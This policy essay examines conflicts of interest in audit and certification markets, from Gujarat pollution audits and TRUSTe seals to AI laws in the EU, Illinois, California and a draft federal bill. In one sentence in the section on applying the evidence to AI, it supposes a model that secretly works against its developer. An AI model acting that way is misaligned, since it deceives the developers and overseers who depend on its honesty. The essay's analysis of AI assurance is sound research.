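Across all the pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the usual system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the reformed system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

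About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where emissions were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where they were less than one and a half times the limit.

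Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms also depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors might take the higher fee and audit no better. Even with re-checks, plants could still seek out lenient auditors if auditors weren't assigned to them. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but warn that the results might fade after two years if the re-checkers began to collude with auditors.

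### Why weak companies may want a seal most

In Gujarat the law determined which plants needed an audit, but companies choose whether to apply for voluntary certification, and those with the most to hide may be the most eager to do so.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known scheme of its kind, were more likely to be untrustworthy than those without one. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to websites with new email addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The difference remained when he adjusted for the sites' popularity and when he compared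 only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests also didn't match TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to bombard its users with email and still qualify for the seal. But people who saw the seal probably took it as a general sign of decent conduct, so the comparison is a fair test of the seal as they understood it.

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated one member, Gratis Internet, and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite a privacy policy prohibiting this.

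TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes to earn it. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman. A scheme can reject 12% of its applicants and still certify many bad ones, and a site can improve but remain worse than the average site that never applied.

The earlier example of strict and lenient certificates shows how this happens. Both went to 95% of sound products, but the strict one went to 10% of unsound products and the lenient one to 80%. Suppose that half of the 2,000 products are still sound, but only 1,000 apply for a certificate, and only 30% of those are sound because vendors with good reputations see less need for one.

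| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Sound products that pass | 285 | 285 |
| Unsound products that pass | 70 | 560 |
| Share of certified products that are sound | 80% | 34% |
| Share of uncertified products that are sound | 43% | 62% |

A buyer who insisted on the lenient certificate would get a sound product only about a third of the time, compared with half the time if they picked at random. The assessors do raise the share of sound products, from 30% of applicants to 34% of those that pass, but that is far too little to make up for the high share of unsound products among applicants.

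Edelman's condition for a seal to be good news is that sound products hold it more often than unsound ones. The lenient certificate fails because 28.5% of sound products hold it, compared with 56% of unsound ones. The strict certificate passes easily, even with the same poor applicants. In practice, it would probably also discourage some makers of unsound products from applying.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter checks, seemed to do better than TRUSTe. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites. That difference is small enough to be chance, and it disappeared when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads. The scheme was also slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed to new applicants. TRUSTe got worse as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's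 later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were.

A lenient scheme can therefore outlast a strict one. Edelman suggests that some users keep trusting a seal because reputable companies held it first, and that others never learn how little it means.

### A code with no outside checks

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself without outside assessors. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole industry fell. In 1989 the industry's US trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to adopt more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

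King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, with other chemical companies. It used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies that joined in 1990 tended to be dirtier than their peers. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the rest of their sector.

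The finding that members improved more slowly is tentative. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that method could use only the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. The safer conclusion is that the study found no sign that membership made companies improve faster.

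Responsible Care had no third-party certification before 2002. King and Lenox contrast it with the US nuclear industry's programme, which had a regulator behind it. The nuclear industry's association twice passed its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that successful programmes tend to have both pressure from campaigners or regulators and clear, impartial checks on compliance.

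*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) also shows, as its main lesson, that regulators matter. It examines US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it. Self-regulation therefore worked worst for the facilities that most needed to change, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

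### How far the evidence applies to AI

Gujarat's audit market resembles the market for checking AI products. In both, the client chooses the auditor, a lenient report is the easiest to sell, and readers rarely repeat the work. The more firms that can do the job, the easier it is for a vendor to shop around for a lenient one.

The few specialists that examine frontier developers are in a different position. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and it would have little to offer if people stopped believing it. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to discipline auditors better when there are only a few of them, though they add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without a regulator. An unpaid assessor still needs access, and if the developer can withdraw it, access can influence the assessor in the same way as a fee.

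The re-checks in Gujarat worked because two laboratories could measure the same smoke and compare it with a legal limit. A second laboratory can re-check a CV-screening tool in a similar way, by running the same version on similar pairs of CVs and seeing whether it finds the same gap between men's and women's scores. A judgement about whether a model would secretly work against its developer is much harder to re-check, because two careful assessors could disagree and nobody would know whether one had been lenient.

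Plants also cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Accurate reports about an AI company will have much less effect if nobody who reads them can penalise the company or stop buying from it.

Another difference is that companies can leave a voluntary scheme. The Gujarat reforms applied to plants already required to submit audits to the regulator, yet about three in ten filed no report in a typical year. If a voluntary AI scheme assigned strict auditors at random, the companies that most needed them might move to a more lenient scheme.

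### New York City's compulsory bias audits

Compulsory audits would seem to solve that problem. The closest test for AI so far is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which covers hiring tools. An employer that uses software to score or screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. Langley (2026) explains in *NYC Local Law 144* that the employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

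The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios for different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It bars auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial stake in its vendor, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

Few employers seem to have published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

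This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided the law doesn't cover theirs. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, a condition the City of New York interprets narrowly. An employer can argue, for instance, that its recruiters give the score no more weight than anything else. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or in breach. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* observes that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

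Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called the responsible city department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one possible breach. The Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

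Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list further problems, including inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and few investigations that the department started itself. Relying on complaints was particularly unsuitable because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool that the employer never mentioned. The employers that disclosed least were therefore the least likely to attract attention.

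The fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a month could be fined up to $44,000. But the fines do little to deter an employer that is very unlikely to be caught. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which may make detection more likely.

Local Law 144 failed at an earlier stage than the Gujarat system. Gujarat's regulator received plenty of reports, many of them false, while New York had trouble establishing who owed a report. Establishing this should be easier under laws on frontier developers, such as the one in Illinois, because those developers are few and well known. It will be harder under laws on ordinary business software, which thousands of employers use out of public view.

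### Taking the choice of assessor away from the company

The reform with the best evidence behind it is to have a third party assign and pay the assessor. Garcia and Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body to do this for AI in the United States. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and act as a neutral intermediary that assigns auditors to audits. Garcia and Singh compare it with the oversight of company accounts, where a board under government supervision regulates the auditors.

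Their plan goes further than the accounting model, because public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

One objection to neutral assignment is the shortage of qualified assessors. If only two organisations can competently examine a frontier model for deception, choosing between them at random achieves little. Each new assessor also has to learn how the developer works and be trusted with its secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. An assessor with a fixed three-year term, for example, would have time to learn and wouldn't need to please the company to keep the job. Random assignment already looks practical for simpler products such as CV-screening tools, which more firms can assess.

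A neutral body may not stay neutral either. Garcia and Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. A clearinghouse under federal oversight could face the same pressure, for instance to assign a lenient auditor to a company the president favours.

Pooled funding removes the direct link between a client's satisfaction and the auditor's fee. It isn't enough on its own, because a plant or AI company that chose its auditor could still pick a lenient one. A flat fee also rewards an auditor for doing as little as possible, so somebody has to check the work.

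The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the clearinghouse proposal. Companies that expect bad results can decline to join, and if many do, the fund will run short. Still, a strict scheme should attract mainly stronger companies, the reverse of the problem with TRUSTe's seal. Buyers could then treat a company's absence as a warning, but only if they notice it. A compulsory fee would prevent companies from opting out, but it would require a law before the clearinghouse could start.

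### Checking the people who check

Random re-checks can deter a dishonest assessor even when they cover only a fraction of the work. If an assessor fakes every report and re-checkers independently repeat one job in five, the chance that they repeat at least one of *n* reports is 1 − 0.8^*n*. An assessor with 15 clients has a 96% chance of facing a re-check within the year, but one with three clients has only a 49% chance. Re-checks should therefore deter firms that test many business products more than specialists who work with a few frontier developers.

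Re-checks are also expensive for frontier models. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit, repeating one in five audits would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost. The company would also have to preserve the exact version the first assessor tested. The typical re-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, and a vendor that updates its tool weekly would have changed it by then.

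A cheaper remedy is to disclose who chose the assessor, who paid, what the assessor examined and what the company refused to show. The bank could then see that nobody had tested the CV tool on senior jobs. But disclosure doesn't change the incentives, and it relies on people reading the details. TRUSTe published its rules, but most people who saw its seal on a web page would never have looked at them. Disclosure is much more useful to a bank with a purchasing department than to a job applicant.

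Accreditation is probably the most popular remedy, but evidence from Gujarat suggests we shouldn't expect too much from it. Auditors there were already certified, and those who filed false readings at ordinary plants filed much more accurate ones at reformed plants, so they had the necessary skills but no reason to use them at ordinary plants. Accreditation helps more when the problem is incompetence, which is a concern in a field as new as AI assurance. To help with conflicts of interest, the accrediting body has to re-examine some of the assessors' work and withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work.

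Experts also disagree about what to accredit. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each assessors need and who should accredit them. Groves and colleagues call accreditation "not a silver bullet" and recommend certifying people in separate tracks, since assessing AI in finance takes different skills from assessing it in social media. Technical standards could make assessors' work more consistent, but some interviewees worried that they could also narrow it.

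A professional code could require assessors to refuse work with too narrow a scope, or to report a client that put pressure on them. Groves and colleagues want the field to develop strong norms and an ethical culture alongside its formal standards. An assessor may find it easier to refuse a demanding client if every competitor would do the same. But King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care's principles, meetings and peer pressure made its members improve faster, so a code also needs a body that investigates complaints and can expel people.

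To build the profession without pressure from regulators, Groves and colleagues recommend that standards and training show how assurance supports clients' business priorities as well as accountability. That is sensible marketing, but it could teach new assessors to see the company as the customer they have to satisfy.

Assessors may also need legal protection. A small non-profit that publishes damaging findings about a rich developer might not survive a lawsuit, even one it would eventually win. A law could protect assessors who act in good faith and follow agreed rules on confidentiality, but such protection can also shelter careless work. For certifiers that issue seals, Edelman recommends the opposite, holding them liable for their worst mistakes if they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. The two ideas are compatible if the law protects assessors from companies that dislike an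 honest report but not from people who relied on a negligent one.

### Whether a weak check is better than none

Defenders of early AI assurance can accept most of this criticism and still argue for going ahead. A flawed assessment may find faults that the company then fixes, even if outsiders cannot rely on the certificate. If TRUSTe was right that every certified site had to make changes, users of those sites gained something. A report also records specific statements, and any that are false can later become evidence. The clustered readings in Gujarat were useless as measurements of pollution, but they helped to expose the auditors once somebody measured the smoke again.

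Even a compromised arrangement can produce useful information. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic was informative despite the redactions, and readers would not have seen it if METR had insisted on perfect independence first.

A weak check does harm when people trust it too much. In the earlier market example, a CV-screening tool with the strict certificate was worth 92 to a buyer on average. If the lenient certificate attracts mostly weak applicants, a tool with it is worth only about 47. A buyer who mistakes the lenient certificate for the strict one could pay almost twice what the tool is worth, and would have done better to ignore certificates.

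Poor assessment can also harm people other than the buyer. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company might use a clean report in court to argue that it took reasonable care, or show it to legislators as a reason not to regulate. The applicant the tool wrongly rejected would then be worse off than if nobody had assessed the tool.

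Weak checks are therefore easier to justify when their results go to people who can see the limits, such as the company's engineers or an expert buyer, than when they become a simple seal for the public. Schemes that issue seals could find out whether they deserve trust by copying Edelman's method. An outside laboratory would test a random sample of certified and uncertified products, and the scheme would publish both failure rates.

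## Giving voluntary assurance legal consequences

An assessor can't fine anybody, so a check affects a company only if somebody else acts on the result. In the earlier example of two developers tempted to break a pledge, better checks made a breach easier to detect but didn't increase the loss that followed. Governments, courts, insurers and customers can impose that loss, or offer a reward for passing. They can accept compliance with a voluntary code as evidence that a company obeys a statute, require audits by law, license private verifiers, or consider the results of a check when they buy a product, insure it or judge a lawsuit.

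### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms. For example, developers of the most powerful models must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the Act gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with comments from more than a thousand participants. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply broadly to general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter only to those that pose systemic risks.

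Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. A signatory can point to the code to help show that it complies. A developer that hasn't signed must show this by other adequate means, and the Commission has warned that such developers may receive more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

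Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No large Chinese developer was on the first list.

Following the code gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. Suppose the Commission doubts that a developer tests its models properly. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the law would presume that it complied, and the Commission would have to show otherwise. A developer that followed the code has useful evidence but no such presumption. No harmonised standards exist yet for general-purpose models.

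Even the presumption doesn't always require an outside assessor. Under the Act, the vendor of a CV-screening tool can generally assess its own product and would get the presumption if it followed the listed standards.

### Outside evaluation under the code

Compulsory outside assessment was one of the most contentious proposals while the experts were drafting the code. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement from the think tank interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for it on safety and commercial grounds. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside assessment of products such as syringes and boilers. They also cited scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that companies can't be relied on to check themselves. Enron and Wirecard are awkward examples because outside auditors approved their accounts for years, which shows that outside assessors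 must also be independent and competent.

The commercial argument is stronger. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a European start-up building on a large developer's model usually cannot negotiate the developer's terms. If the developer paid for the model to be tested once, its business users would not each have to try to test it themselves. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, which works out at $600 per business if 1,000 businesses rely on the same audit. Each business would still have to test its own application, as Singapore's pilot showed.

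Soder and Oueslati recommended requiring outside assessment unless a developer had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final code came close to this. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if they can't find an evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

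The code's second exemption covers a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. The developer makes that judgement first, but the AI Office can challenge it. The developer also chooses the evaluator and doesn't have to publish the evaluator's full report.

The AI Office said that during the code's first year it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. The Office has been able to seek fines since August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies in its first serious cases, had both signed the code, so signing doesn't prevent an investigation. No formal proceedings had begun by early December, so it isn't yet known how much weight the Commission will give the code when it decides a case.

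The code's promises may also be hard to enforce. Signatories are supposed to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, yet according to Brando Benifei the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The main weakness of this mechanism is that help in proving compliance is valuable only to a company that expects someone to ask for proof, and an evaluation unit of 36 people can't ask very often.

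### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. The main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The law uses the same computing threshold for frontier models as California's SB 53. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

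The auditor reports each year on whether the developer has complied, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements. Auditors must have relevant expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest. Developers must give them the materials they need. According to a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, *SB 813* (2026), the report must also name the people who did the work and disclose their methods and any conflicts of interest.

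These rules exclude some compromised auditors and make others easier to spot. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want the contract again next year. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive, and their certificates and term limits didn't keep them honest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information removed and explain why. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that state officials also receive the redacted version, and that the law gives them no explicit right to see the full one. Redaction can remove important evidence. In METR's work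 at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lawyers disagree about what the auditor has to examine. DLA Piper thinks the audit covers only the Act's section on safety frameworks, while Cooley thinks it covers the whole Act. The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. On DLA Piper's reading, an auditor might check whether a developer followed its own incident procedure but not whether it met the state's deadline.

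On either reading, the audit's main weakness is that it largely measures a developer against a framework the developer wrote. The law lists topics that the framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk and the security of model weights, but doesn't set the thresholds. A developer can therefore get a clean report more easily by promising less.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels costs $1 million or more, so skipping its first audit could save a developer about as much as it would risk in fines. A large developer probably wouldn't skip the audit, because the breach would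 be obvious and embarrassing. It has more reason to buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law.

Audits could have larger consequences in other cases. Cooley warns that their findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. The prospect of a lawsuit gives developers a good reason to fix problems before an audit, but also a reason to prefer auditors who put as little as possible in writing.

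### California's voluntary verifiers

California's legislators have repeatedly considered compulsory AI audits and dropped them. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits, and early versions of bills on health care and companion chatbots also required outside audits. Trade associations told legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. Their objection was reasonable, but few people will train as auditors until the law requires someone to hire them. Illinois dealt with this by passing an audit requirement early and delaying its start.

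In September 2026 California instead passed two laws about the auditors. SB 813, whose final text appears on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for withdrawing a designation, for example because of a conflict of interest or a misleading report. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but its payment can't depend on the result.

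The companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered people can't carry out certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These are assessments of the controls or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so the restriction probably won't stop an academic from testing a public chatbot.

OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept audits done for similar rules.

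SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO. Its main legal incentive to do so is a provision about lawsuits over harm caused by AI. If the defendant has had an audit that meets an identified standard, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court might well have considered the audit anyway, so the provision may not persuade many developers to pay for one.

The original bill offered a much bigger reward. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that if a designated body had certified a model, its developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care when sued over an injury or property damage. This is a limited safe harbour, because the other side can overcome the presumption with enough evidence. Legislators removed the provision, but Hadfield and Freedman report that a bill in Ohio would offer the same protection to developers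 that submit to verification by a licensed IVO.

Such a presumption is much weaker than immunity. People who sue for negligence already have to prove that the defendant was careless, so the presumption's effect would depend on how much extra evidence courts demanded. But victims rarely have access to a developer's records, so even a modest extra burden could defeat a good claim. A developer certified by a lenient verifier would gain this advantage without making its model any safer.

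### Licensed verifiers in the draft federal law

The most detailed plan for licensed verifiers is a U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed IVO within a year of the law's passage, and again every six months after that.

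Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the verifier would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows them. Under the draft, a model is acceptably safe if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through specified routes such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

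A developer with a weak framework could therefore fail. But verifiers would find the test extremely hard to apply. Suppose a model speeds up medical research and also has a one in 100,000 chance of helping to cause a pandemic. Deciding whether that is acceptable takes political as well as technical judgement, and Hadfield and Freedman argue that such choices belong to the government. The draft would have a federal official approve each verifier's methods, which only partly solves the problem. The technical judgement is difficult too, because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes, there is little agreement about the key risks and it is still very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

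The verifier would have strong rights of access, including to unredacted records, staff and systems. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also issue the licences. The Center could order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, much as the engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. A developer that broke the rules on verification could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a continuing violation. Going without a verifier for a year could cost it $365 million, a far stronger deterrent than the fines in Illinois.

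But the public would learn less than in Illinois. Developers wouldn't have to publish their audit reports, which would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The Center would publish only summaries that combine findings from several audits, so a business choosing between two developers might never learn that one had done badly.

The draft also protects verifiers, but not developers, from most lawsuits. If a model caused a catastrophe after a licensed verifier had assessed it, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was only careless would not be liable. The argument for this protection is that few organisations could afford to do the work if one mistake exposed them to billions of dollars in claims. But the protection also removes a major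 reason to be careful, and goes well beyond shielding verifiers from developers that dislike an honest report.

The draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would leave them free to regulate how companies deploy and use AI, but it could override at least part of SB 315. The ban on state laws and the verification rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers might go through only four or five rounds of audits in that time, which is hardly enough to show whether verification prevents rare disasters.

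### Competition and the most lenient verifier

Hadfield and Freedman want several verifiers to compete for licences in each area of risk. The government would set the outcome, such as a limit on biological risk, and each verifier would propose its own way of testing for it. Verifiers could then improve their tests without waiting for an agency to rewrite its rules, and developers would benefit from choosing a verifier with quicker or less disruptive methods. Countries without the capacity to assess frontier models could accept results from licensed verifiers elsewhere. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, sponsored SB 813.

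Their historical examples support licensing better than they support competition. One is FINRA, a private body that regulates US brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. It works partly because a firm that finds FINRA too strict can't switch to a more lenient rival.

Credit rating is a closer parallel. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators gave legal weight to the ratings of a few recognised agencies, while the banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

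The same thing could happen with AI verifiers. Suppose a certificate gives a developer legal protection worth $5 million, whichever licensed verifier issues it.

| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Value of legal protection | $5 million | $5 million |
| Verifier's fee | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of fixing faults in order to pass | $2 million | $0 |
| Net gain to the developer | $2 million | $4.5 million |

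The developer gains more from the lenient verifier, and so would its rivals. Competition would then reward the verifier that found the fewest faults.

A regulator can counter this by withdrawing licences. Suppose it catches the lenient verifier with probability *q* before the developer needs the protection, and that this makes the certificate worthless. The developer's average gain from choosing that verifier is then 5(1 − *q*) − 0.5 million dollars. This is less than the $2 million from the strict verifier only if *q* is greater than 0.5. A regulator that catches lenient verifiers less than half the time won't change the developer's choice, unless it also penalises developers for choosing them.

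The federal draft includes several safeguards of this kind. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The Center would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it found that the verifier had misled it, that the verifier's methods had become obsolete, or that models the verifier had verified were not safe enough. The last ground is hard to apply to rare catastrophes, because years may pass without one whether a verifier is lenient or strict. Revocation is also a less credible threat with only two or three verifiers, since the others may not have time to take over the work.

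Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, expects reputation to discipline auditors. It cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's books. The penalty was severe, but it came after investors had lost their money.

According to the California committee's analysis, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework recommended government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they wouldn't depend financially on any one developer. It also recommended that evaluators publish their reviews, including whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. But both SB 813 and the federal draft let developers choose their own verifiers, so pooled funding alone wouldn't stop developers from picking lenient ones.

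### Customers, insurers and courts

A large customer can make a check compulsory for its suppliers without a new law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California now requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks including bias and harmful content. The US Department of Defense has gone further in cybersecurity, where its contractors used to vouch for their own compliance with a federal standard. In November 2025, the department began phasing in contracts that require some of them to have a certificate from an outside assessor.

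A vendor that wants the contract has a clear reason to comply. It also has a reason to be truthful, because a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment under a US federal contract can owe three times the government's losses. Buyers can update their requirements with each new contract, which is much easier than amending a statute.

Procurement is limited by the buyer's leverage and priorities. A small business can't dictate terms to OpenAI or Google, while a large buyer can but may not want more safety. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its purchasing power to demand fewer restrictions.

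Insurers can offer lower premiums to companies that pass a check, or refuse to cover those that don't. They have done this successfully with other technologies. In 1894 insurers in Chicago backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment for fire risks, and it became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on many appliances. The AIUC-1 standard applies a similar idea to AI agents.

Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which products caused them, but the worst losses from frontier AI are rare and could be far larger than any policy would cover. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and its developer has insurance for up to $100 million. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the insurer would expect to pay only $100,000. A safeguard that removed the risk would save the insurer a tenth of what it saved society, so even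 a perfectly calculated premium discount would be much too small.

Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care whether or not it has signed a voluntary code, and a court may look at industry standards to decide what counts as reasonable. People have already sued AI developers over chatbots that allegedly contributed to self-harm. In such a case, having passed a respected outside check would be useful evidence in a developer's defence. A developer that had ignored a common safeguard would have to explain why.

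Courts don't have to accept an industry's own idea of reasonable care. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tugs had working radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an appeal court still held that these two were unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company could likewise follow a voluntary code in full and still lose in court.

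That makes negligence law harder to manipulate than a certificate, but less predictable. It is also slow, because a court can act only after someone has been harmed and has sued.

### Comparing the mechanisms

The third column describes the federal draft, because California's verifiers have so little legal force.

| | EU code | Illinois audit | Federal draft | Contracts, insurance and negligence |
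|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Independent experts, subject to official approval | The state lists topics, and the developer writes the framework | Verifiers, subject to federal approval | The buyer or insurer in advance, or a court afterwards |
| Who can punish the company? | The Commission | The state attorney general | The federal attorney general, and state ones who opt in | The customer, the insurer or a court |
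| How fast can the rules change? | In months; the first version took about ten | Quickly for the framework, but the statute needs a vote | Quickly for methods, but the statute needs a vote | At the next renewal for contracts; over years for case law |
| What if the assessor is wrong? | The Commission can still fine the developer | The state can still penalise the developer | The verifier may lose its licence, but victims can rarely sue it | The customer or insurer may bear the loss, and a court can reject the report |

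Private parties write most of the rules that can change fastest. That speed helps with the pacing problem, but it also lets a developer weaken its framework as quickly as it can improve it.

A company's freedom can also change separately on each of four choices: whether to adopt a rule, comply with it, disclose what it did, and allow outside checks. This table includes SB 813 but not negligence.

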